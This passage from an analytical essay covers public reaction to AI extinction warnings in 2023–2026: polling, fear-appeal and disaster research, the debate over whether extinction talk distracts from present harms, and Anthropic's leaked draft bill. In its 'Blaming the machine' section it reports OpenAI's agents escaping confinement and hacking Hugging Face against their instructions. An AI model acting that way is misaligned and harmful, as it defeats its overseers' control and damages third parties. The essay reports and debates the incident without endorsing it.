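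Concern fell by about ten points during a period that began with some of the most prominent warnings yet. The warnings may have kept it from falling further, but they clearly did not set off growing fear. Concern probably fell because people got used to ChatGPT and the news moved on to other subjects. Ignorance doesn't explain the remaining concern very well, because at the end of 2024 concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

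In Britain, by contrast, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point increase in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking, and linked it to that year's warnings. Respondents were choosing the biggest dangers from among many, so the share naming AI could rise without anyone feeling more afraid. ChatGPT had also just made AI a familiar subject, and the poll cannot separate its effect from that of the warnings.

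American concern then began to rise again. YouGov found that more people were worried about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). That was almost back to the 40% of 2023. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47%. Gallup published these results before Coxon resigned, so public opinion was already turning against AI when his posts appeared.

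Americans worry about AI mainly for reasons other than extinction. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms. Of these people, 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, 56% about becoming unable to think without it, and 52% about misinformation. Fewer people were concerned about AI "going rogue" than about criminals, surveillance or terrorism. Anthropic's summary implies that between a quarter and a half worried about rogue AI, because every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people and only three worried a majority.

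### Worry after the warnings

Pollsters quickly asked about AI after Coxon's posts of 8 September. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% thought the risk was very small or absent (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

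That headline describes belief as fear. The poll measured how big respondents thought the risk was, and someone can think it is "moderate" without being afraid. Landymore also writes that the public is "buying" what AI leaders say. About half of the respondents did think that the leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But people can believe that someone is sincere without trusting them, and in another poll that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

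The second poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own. Concern seems to have grown in both countries where YouGov tracks the subject, judging by the title of its report on British opinion that week, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

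The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The published results do not include a question about extinction. The closest question was about the government's priorities, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

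These figures are more than double one from an earlier poll, but the polls are too different to show a change in public fear, so they are not evidence that the warnings increased it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the earlier poll, in which The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. "Likely" sets a much higher bar than "at least a moderate risk", and registered voters are not the same group as all adults.

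| Date of survey | People asked | What they said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | The same | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | The same | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
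| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Labow |
| Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Quinnipiac allows a better comparison, though on a different question, because it polled Americans about AI in both March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Coxon's warning dominated the news. If those events had badly frightened most people, some of that fear would probably have shown up in the answers. But the question is about daily life, and someone who expects AI to help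 with everyday tasks and later kill everyone might not know how to answer it.

Politics seems to affect who becomes worried. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Concern rose among liberals but not conservatives, even though the arguments about superintelligence are not obviously liberal. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Donald Trump had dismissed the warnings, and many of his supporters may have followed his lead.

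The divide is smaller on other questions. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Republicans and Democrats were also about equally keen for the government to keep AI under human control. Still, the gap in YouGov's figures supports a fear funders have had, that publicity could tie the subject to one party.

### Why belief seldom becomes action

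In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, only roughly 2% did both. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. Most of the voters who listed AI apparently had something else in mind, perhaps their jobs.

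The headline's "don't care" is too harsh, because a voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care on the grounds that politicians might do something about them. A person might also tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" after no more than a few seconds' thought. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it with the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending the right would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. If he is right, the belief could start to affect votes very quickly after an accident. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis.

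*From catastrophic to concrete*, written by the think tank Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. It suggests several psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They are also bad at judging exponential growth, so a technology that keeps doubling in ability seems far off until it is close. And extinction is unlike anything in their own lives that they could use as a reference point, such as a child's homework or a job in a call centre.

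The paper supports this with a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper also draws on surveys in five countries to identify two groups, which it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", that are especially open to messages about everyday harms and more likely than others to take part in civic action. It recommends campaigning on everyday concerns, in the hope that the resulting political pressure will also lead to laws that reduce the larger risks.

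People can easily call a message motivating without acting on it, so message tests are limited evidence of what they would do. The strategy may also do little to reduce existential risk, because people worried about jobs and children might demand taxes on automation and age limits for chatbots, which would do almost nothing about a misaligned superintelligence. Independent safety standards could address both these everyday worries and existential risk, and 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported such standards even if they slowed AI down. Campaigners would still have to shift the public's attention from jobs and children to superintelligence, and some people might feel deceived when they learned the campaign's real purpose.

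Psychologists have studied a similar problem in public health since the 1950s. A "fear appeal" is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening booklets made students more favourable to vaccination, but fear alone did not get them to the clinic. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28% of them got the injection, compared with 3% of the students who were not given the map and the request.

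The communication researcher Kim Witte later developed a theory that fits this result. In it, a person who hears of a threat first judges how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether anything would reduce the threat and whether they could do it themselves. People who judge efficacy to be high try to control the danger, while those who judge it to be low try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it.

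Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, broadly agree that efficacy matters but disagree about what happens without it. Witte and Mike Allen found in 2000 that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most with a strong message about what to do, and provoked the most defensiveness without one. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues looked only at experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They concluded that threats worked only when efficacy was high. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals worked better with an efficacy message but still had some effect without one. They identified no circumstances in which the appeals backfired.

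The average effect in Tannenbaum's analysis was small but real, at 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher on the measured attitude, intention or behaviour than about 61% of the people who did not see it.

Almost all of this research concerns threats people can protect themselves from, such as smoking or disease, but individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from superintelligence. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up the *Terminator* films and said he didn't know where AI would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He was more worried about self-driving trucks taking his job.

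Individuals can influence AI mostly through collective action, such as voting, joining a campaign or contacting a politician, which works only if many others do the same. The AP-NORC poll suggests that people have little faith in party politics here, since about four in ten trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was angry about the lack of regulation, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't think the Democrats would do any better. Witte's theory predicts that people will change the subject if they are warned that AI could kill everyone and that politicians are useless, and this seems to be roughly what most of The Argument's voters had done.

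The same theory predicts more action from people who can do something on their own. Laboratory staff organised their open letter on pacing AI development before Coxon posted anything, and senators responded to his posts within days. This gives some support to aiming warnings at researchers and officials. Warnings may still need to reach the public, though, since senators pay attention partly because voters are listening too.

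### Panic, and the people who expect it

Sociologists have spent decades looking for panic in disasters and have found little, although fear of panic is an old reason for keeping bad news from the public. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of disaster sociology, used "panic" to mean flight in which people lose self-control and ignore everyone else. He expected to find many examples when he began his research around 1950, but concluded that it was rare.

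The evidence comes mainly from survivors. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements to the police and found that most had left in an orderly way and many had helped others, even as the danger grew. After the London bombings of July 2005, the psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from people who had been on the trains. In those accounts, passengers often helped each other and rarely behaved selfishly, although many had feared they would die.

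People sometimes respond far more strongly to a warning than officials want. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That was a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the area. Most drove to stay with relatives, which is not panic in Quarantelli's sense, and officials had given them confusing and contradictory information. The evacuation still disrupted many lives, which officials might want to avoid even if nobody panics.

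Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials and business leaders overestimate how easily the public panics, and called one version of this problem "elite panic". Leaders who expect panic may withhold information or play down a danger, and people then have less time to prepare and less reason to believe the next announcement. The AAAI panel's 2009 plan to reassure the public partly fits this pattern.

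These findings only partly apply to AI. A fire lasts for minutes and everybody can see the smoke, whereas a warning about superintelligence concerns something invisible that may be years away. People facing a slower threat might empty their pension funds, drop out of university or decide not to have children, and disaster researchers would not have counted any of these as panic. Some of these decisions might be reasonable for someone who expected the world to end by 2030.

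The weeks after Coxon's posts were nevertheless a fair test of whether a prominent warning makes the public panic. The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed in late September did not sound panicky. Stewart was deeply concerned about AI's effects on children but used it regularly to prepare her lessons. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, thought AI would keep progressing and said the speed "doesn't really bother me". A few interviews cannot represent a country, but the month's polls show no sign of mass panic either.

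Careful versions of the research-only position do not depend on public panic. The harms that Holden Karnofsky expected from publicity in 2016, for example, could all occur without it.

### Distress, threats and violence

A warning can seriously harm a few of the people who hear it, even if the public as a whole stays calm. Some will be children, and others will already be anxious or depressed. This harm matters morally as well as practically, because a person who spends two years in dread has suffered whether or not the catastrophe happens.

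There is little clinical evidence about fear of AI extinction, and the nearest large comparison is climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey did not diagnose anyone, and many respondents had also lived through floods, fires or heatwaves. But it does show that worry about a global danger can be widespread and painful without causing visible disorder. Much of the distress accompanied a belief that governments were failing to act, so silence from scientists might not have spared these young people much of it.

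Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew worse during long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are sometimes mentioned together with fear of AI, but they involve harm from using the technology, so they are not evidence about the effect of warnings.

A few incidents have involved threats or violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after police received a report of a man threatening to harm people near its offices. Wired reported that the company believed he had been associated with Stop AI, a group that is committed to nonviolence and said it had cut ties with him.

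In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Nobody was injured. Federal prosecutors alleged that the man had travelled from Texas and was carrying a document that discussed the danger AI posed to humanity and named AI executives. If the allegation is correct, fear of extinction was at least part of his stated motive. Even so, he might have become violent without the warnings, since people who commit such attacks often have other grievances or are mentally ill.

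Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but even a very low rate would matter with a large audience. If a warning moved one listener in 20 million to violence, a lecture to 180 people would almost certainly produce no attackers, but a message that reached 100 million would produce about five. Public outreach therefore carries a risk that expert discussion mostly avoids, even if nearly everyone responds sensibly. Public warnings about abortion, animal testing or climate change also carry this risk, and few people think that scientists or campaigners should stop talking about those subjects.

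Speakers may have some control over the risk that their warnings lead to violence. A message that everyone will die, that particular people are to blame and that no lawful action can help would leave a desperate listener with very few options. Research on fear appeals suggests that warnings should include something useful people can do. But that research concerns ordinary audiences, and nobody has tested whether this also prevents violence.

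## Whether talk of extinction displaces present harms, and whom it serves

Many critics of extinction warnings worry less about panic than about lost attention. While legislators, researchers and voters discuss a superintelligence that may never exist, present AI systems can misjudge job applicants, track people's faces, spread falsehoods and replace workers. Critics often combine this displacement argument with the complaint that AI companies profit from the warnings, but either claim could be true without the other.

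### The case that attention is limited

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The fullest version of the argument appeared that summer in Noema magazine. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that institutions have limited capacity. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders support whatever society treats as a priority. People also follow each other's attention, so a whole country can end up focused on the same issue. The article concludes that making extinction a "global priority" takes time and money from work on privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and jobs, and perhaps from climate change and pandemics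 too.

They compare AI with asteroids. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is so unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

They also describe how rules could conflict. Restricting the public release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it might also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They claim that prioritising extinction risk may weaken the response to known harms, but that the reverse isn't true.

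The asymmetry is the weakest part of the essay, because if attention is limited, a regulator who spends the year on deepfakes also has less time for the risk of losing control of AI. Richards and colleagues would probably reply that work on present problems, such as AI that manipulates people, also protects against a future superintelligence. Some of it does, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

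The asteroid comparison depends on the probability. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, almost everyone would agree that other problems should come first. If it is closer to the 10% that Evan Hubinger gave, drawing some attention away from those problems is right. Richards and colleagues thought that extinction by AI went well beyond the science of 2023, and that people would get plenty of warning because a hostile AI would first need a fully automated economy. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about the size of the risk.

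Critics made the argument again in autumn 2026. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and military AI. Marcus defended Jacob Coxon against personal attacks but still thought constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's real problems worse. *UW's Emily Bender* (Focal News, 2026) reports the linguist's warning that hype steers regulators towards hypothetical risks.

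In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker discusses who sets the agenda. She says that most people in the technology industry don't need to worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a loan or parole. Extinction may therefore seem a more natural worry to them than it does to people AI already harms.

### The Zurich experiments

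In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the argument is true of individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

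Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present dangers, or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. They realised that answers might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its importance, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, on scales from 1 to 10. In the third study, they used all three measures.

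| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
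| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would pass by luck. The adjusted values allow for this.

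The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, which is the opposite of displacement, and these include the only estimate that is clearly statistically significant (+0.18, in the first study). In the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

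The exception is the second study's 0.42-point fall in participants' ratings of how much immediate harms would matter. This is the largest effect in the table, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the adjustment. The displacement argument predicts such a fall, because a biased hiring program may look trivial beside the end of the world. But the third study was larger and found a small rise. Its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so its result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.4 points.

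These experiments test only part of the displacement argument. Reading five headlines in a few minutes is very different from following months of news coverage. Participants can also rate every danger highly, so ratings don't capture the choices a legislative committee must make about which hearings to hold. The first two studies did ask people to rank outcomes, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Nor does voters' level of concern show what happens to budgets, front pages or laws. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes, with suitable modesty, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

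Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, responded to the paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that the experiments covered only individual opinion, and that people also worry about distraction among groups that lobby for laws. He thought events had not borne out that worry either.

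### Laws, grants and newspapers

What governments did after the 2023 warnings offers a rough test of whether talk of extinction draws institutions away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came that October, a few months after the statement on extinction, and dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as larger dangers. The next year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite both cases and conclude that the displacement argument is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the laws they cite.

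The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk covered dangers linked to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it would be less convincing if every international meeting on AI made the same choice.

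Funding for work on AI's present harms continued after the warnings about extinction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. Still, the early figures don't show the serious harm to this work that critics expected.

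News coverage also gives the critics little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks reported by news media in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, into six groups. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal risks, cognitive risks, unsafe content, existential risks and, just behind those, environmental risks. The low ranking of environmental risks fits the critics' complaint that some present harms get too little attention, but talk of extinction can hardly be the cause when it also received so little coverage.

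*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with the academic papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The press emphasized harms people can already see more than the papers did. Misinformation, for example, was more prominent in the news than in the papers, where it ranked seventh, with 46% mentioning it. If anything is drawing attention away from such harms, it may be researchers' interests more than newspapers' interest in catastrophe.

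Both news studies came out before the events of September 2026, when extinction led the news for days. For much of the time before then, there was little talk of extinction that could have distracted people from present harms. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had moved on from the subject after 2023 and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Even in September, the public had not forgotten about data centres. Most respondents to that month's Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly.

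None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Grants for work on bias rose after 2023, but they might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might also have risen more slowly, since the warnings may have made AI in general seem more urgent. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some displacement is possible. Their example is cleaning bias out of training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

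### Danger as a sales pitch

The complaint about companies predates their plans to sell shares. In 2023 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark why the people building AI were leading the call to fear it. He suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than addressing errors, bias and energy use. He also suggested that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so a business that doesn't buy it may fall behind. Governments might likewise decide they must not let China build it first.

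Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same case after Coxon's posts, arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, is more careful about motives in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds capable of handling office email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, and investors who pay record prices want to own an exceptional technology.

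Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries normally play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. But being deadlier doesn't make a cigarette more useful, whereas an AI that could outwit all of humanity would presumably also be very good at office work, so a warning about AI can also advertise it. Their reply about investment is stronger. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

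Nobody seems to have tested the marketing claim directly. A researcher could show investors or business customers a description of an AI product with and without a warning about extinction, and ask what they would pay.

### When the warnings began, and who gave them

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the marketing, distraction and regulation explanations for talk of extinction are all "clearly false". His best evidence is the timing. Dario Amodei discussed whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in a recorded debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 1965, when there were no AI products to sell, I. J. Good had already written about an intelligence explosion.

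Alexander also describes a dispute inside OpenAI in 2017. Amodei feared that companies would race each other and neglect safety, so he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. If the warnings had been a sales strategy, Brockman should have been the first to see their value.

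Many of the people warning about AI have no company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, an academic and one of the founders of deep learning, began advocating for AI safety in 2023, and a 2024 survey that Alexander cites found widespread concern among AI researchers, most of them academics. Others were willing to lose money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he thought this might cost him about $2 million in shares.

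Alexander overstates some of this. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google for a decade, and Alexander himself mentions Hinton's resignation. He also counts Paul Christiano among those who left OpenAI, although Christiano had joined its board the month before. Still, a conspiracy would need to include people who never worked for an AI laboratory and people who gave their warnings before the laboratories existed.

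This reply works against the claim that the warnings are a plot, but it doesn't answer Serazio or Calo, who accept that most of the people giving warnings are sincere. A company can benefit from its founder's honest fears and choose which ones to publicise and when, so we can infer little about a press strategy in 2026 from evidence from 2013.

Whether the warnings have helped the companies matters more, and that may depend on the audience. A dangerous technology might impress investors and business customers but make voters want to ban it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) uses their campaign to argue that the left should take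 the danger seriously instead of dismissing it as hype that helps big technology companies. A company that wanted only to sell software would have no reason to encourage a ban on its most ambitious product.

AI companies have become less popular, but the warnings may not be the main cause, since Americans were already turning against AI before Coxon resigned. Their unpopularity did not stop Anthropic from going public in November.

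One can also question the motives of people who play down extinction risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, now runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. A company that expects strict rules on powerful models has an obvious reason to call extinction a distraction. Having such an interest doesn't make these people, or Amodei, wrong.

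### Anthropic's draft bill

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. In AI, the fear is that a few large companies will convince governments that the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to build.

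Some evidence comes from a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill, which Anthropic had been showing confidentially to members of Congress and Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A federal judge would make the decision. Laboratories could pay the independent evaluators who assessed them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

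Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a court could stop a model for 45 days. The draft included thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue. Thresholds like these usually limit a law to the biggest developers, including Anthropic, so the draft does not look like an attempt to drive out small rivals.

The angriest critics of Anthropic's AI bill worry about extinction and thought the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it demanded much less than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Gold (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* how Anthropic, which had a reputation for promoting safety, suddenly had to defend itself.

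Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the company's draft bill put ideas it had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it wants, and that this draft could become the starting point for negotiations.

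The draft supports the suspicion that Anthropic tries to shape the rules in its own interest. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points to an earlier example in California, where the company opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker law. Anthropic did soften its position on SB 1047 after lawmakers amended the bill. But neither case fits the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to win strict rules that only they can meet. Anthropic asked for fairly mild rules in private while publicly warning of an enormous danger, and those warnings made the draft harder to defend.

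### Blaming the machine

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and does not think the warnings are purely a cynical marketing ploy. But he thinks the warnings can draw attention away from fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, and make the technology look more impressive than it is. His more original complaint is that they shift responsibility from companies to machines.

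His example is the summer's escape by OpenAI's agents, which hacked Hugging Face. News reports said that the AI had "gone rogue", like "some silicon serial killer". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he cites, instead blames poor security at OpenAI. In her account, the company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

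In Prospect magazine, Ball extends the argument to the whole debate. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting the idea that brilliant men create inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that nobody can stop technical progress. Anyone who accepts that story will treat AI researchers as the natural authorities on whether AI will kill everyone. He calls this "narrative capture" and says the way to challenge it is to question the framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

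Ball is right that "rogue AI" can be a convenient excuse, but Mitchell's explanation does not remove the danger. The engineers made mistakes, and the model also did something its instructions forbade. People who worry about loss of control are worried partly about companies that can't keep an AI system confined or don't notice when it escapes. The warnings don't always excuse companies, either. Coxon accused the laboratories, not their models, of gambling with people's lives. Fear of superintelligence has also led to demands for bans and inspections, which are ways of holding companies responsible.

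### Whether the same complaints apply to research

Richards and colleagues say that research on existential risk should continue. Some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would be useful straight away. But they object to making extinction a global priority, so on this point they are close to the research-only position.

Their premise about limited resources does apply to research, though. A doctoral student who chooses alignment is not studying facial recognition, and a university that hires one specialist may not be able to afford the other. The effect on donations is less clear, because a donor who funds safety research out of concern about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness rather than to work on biased algorithms. Nobody has measured how many researchers or grants would have gone to present harms instead.

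Companies can also influence research without publicity. Jecker and her colleagues cite a Stanford analysis of writing on AI ethics, which found that authors with industry ties produced 71% more publications than academics between 2014 and 2022. She thinks these authors have a conflict of interest and should not lead the public debate. Leaving the subject to experts would give these authors more influence unless funders made sure enough of the experts were independent.

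Calo's criticism also applies to quiet research, perhaps more than he intended. He expected companies to respond to fears of extinction with vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, which would cost them very little. To a company, a research programme without public pressure looks roughly like this. Public campaigns have produced threats that would cost companies more, including the proposed ban on superintelligence.

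Regulatory capture is also easier when few people are watching. Anthropic had shown its draft AI safety bill to only a few congressional offices before the leak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the company's promise to change the bill four days after Politico made it public.

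## Speaking in public when experts disagree and the odds are guesses

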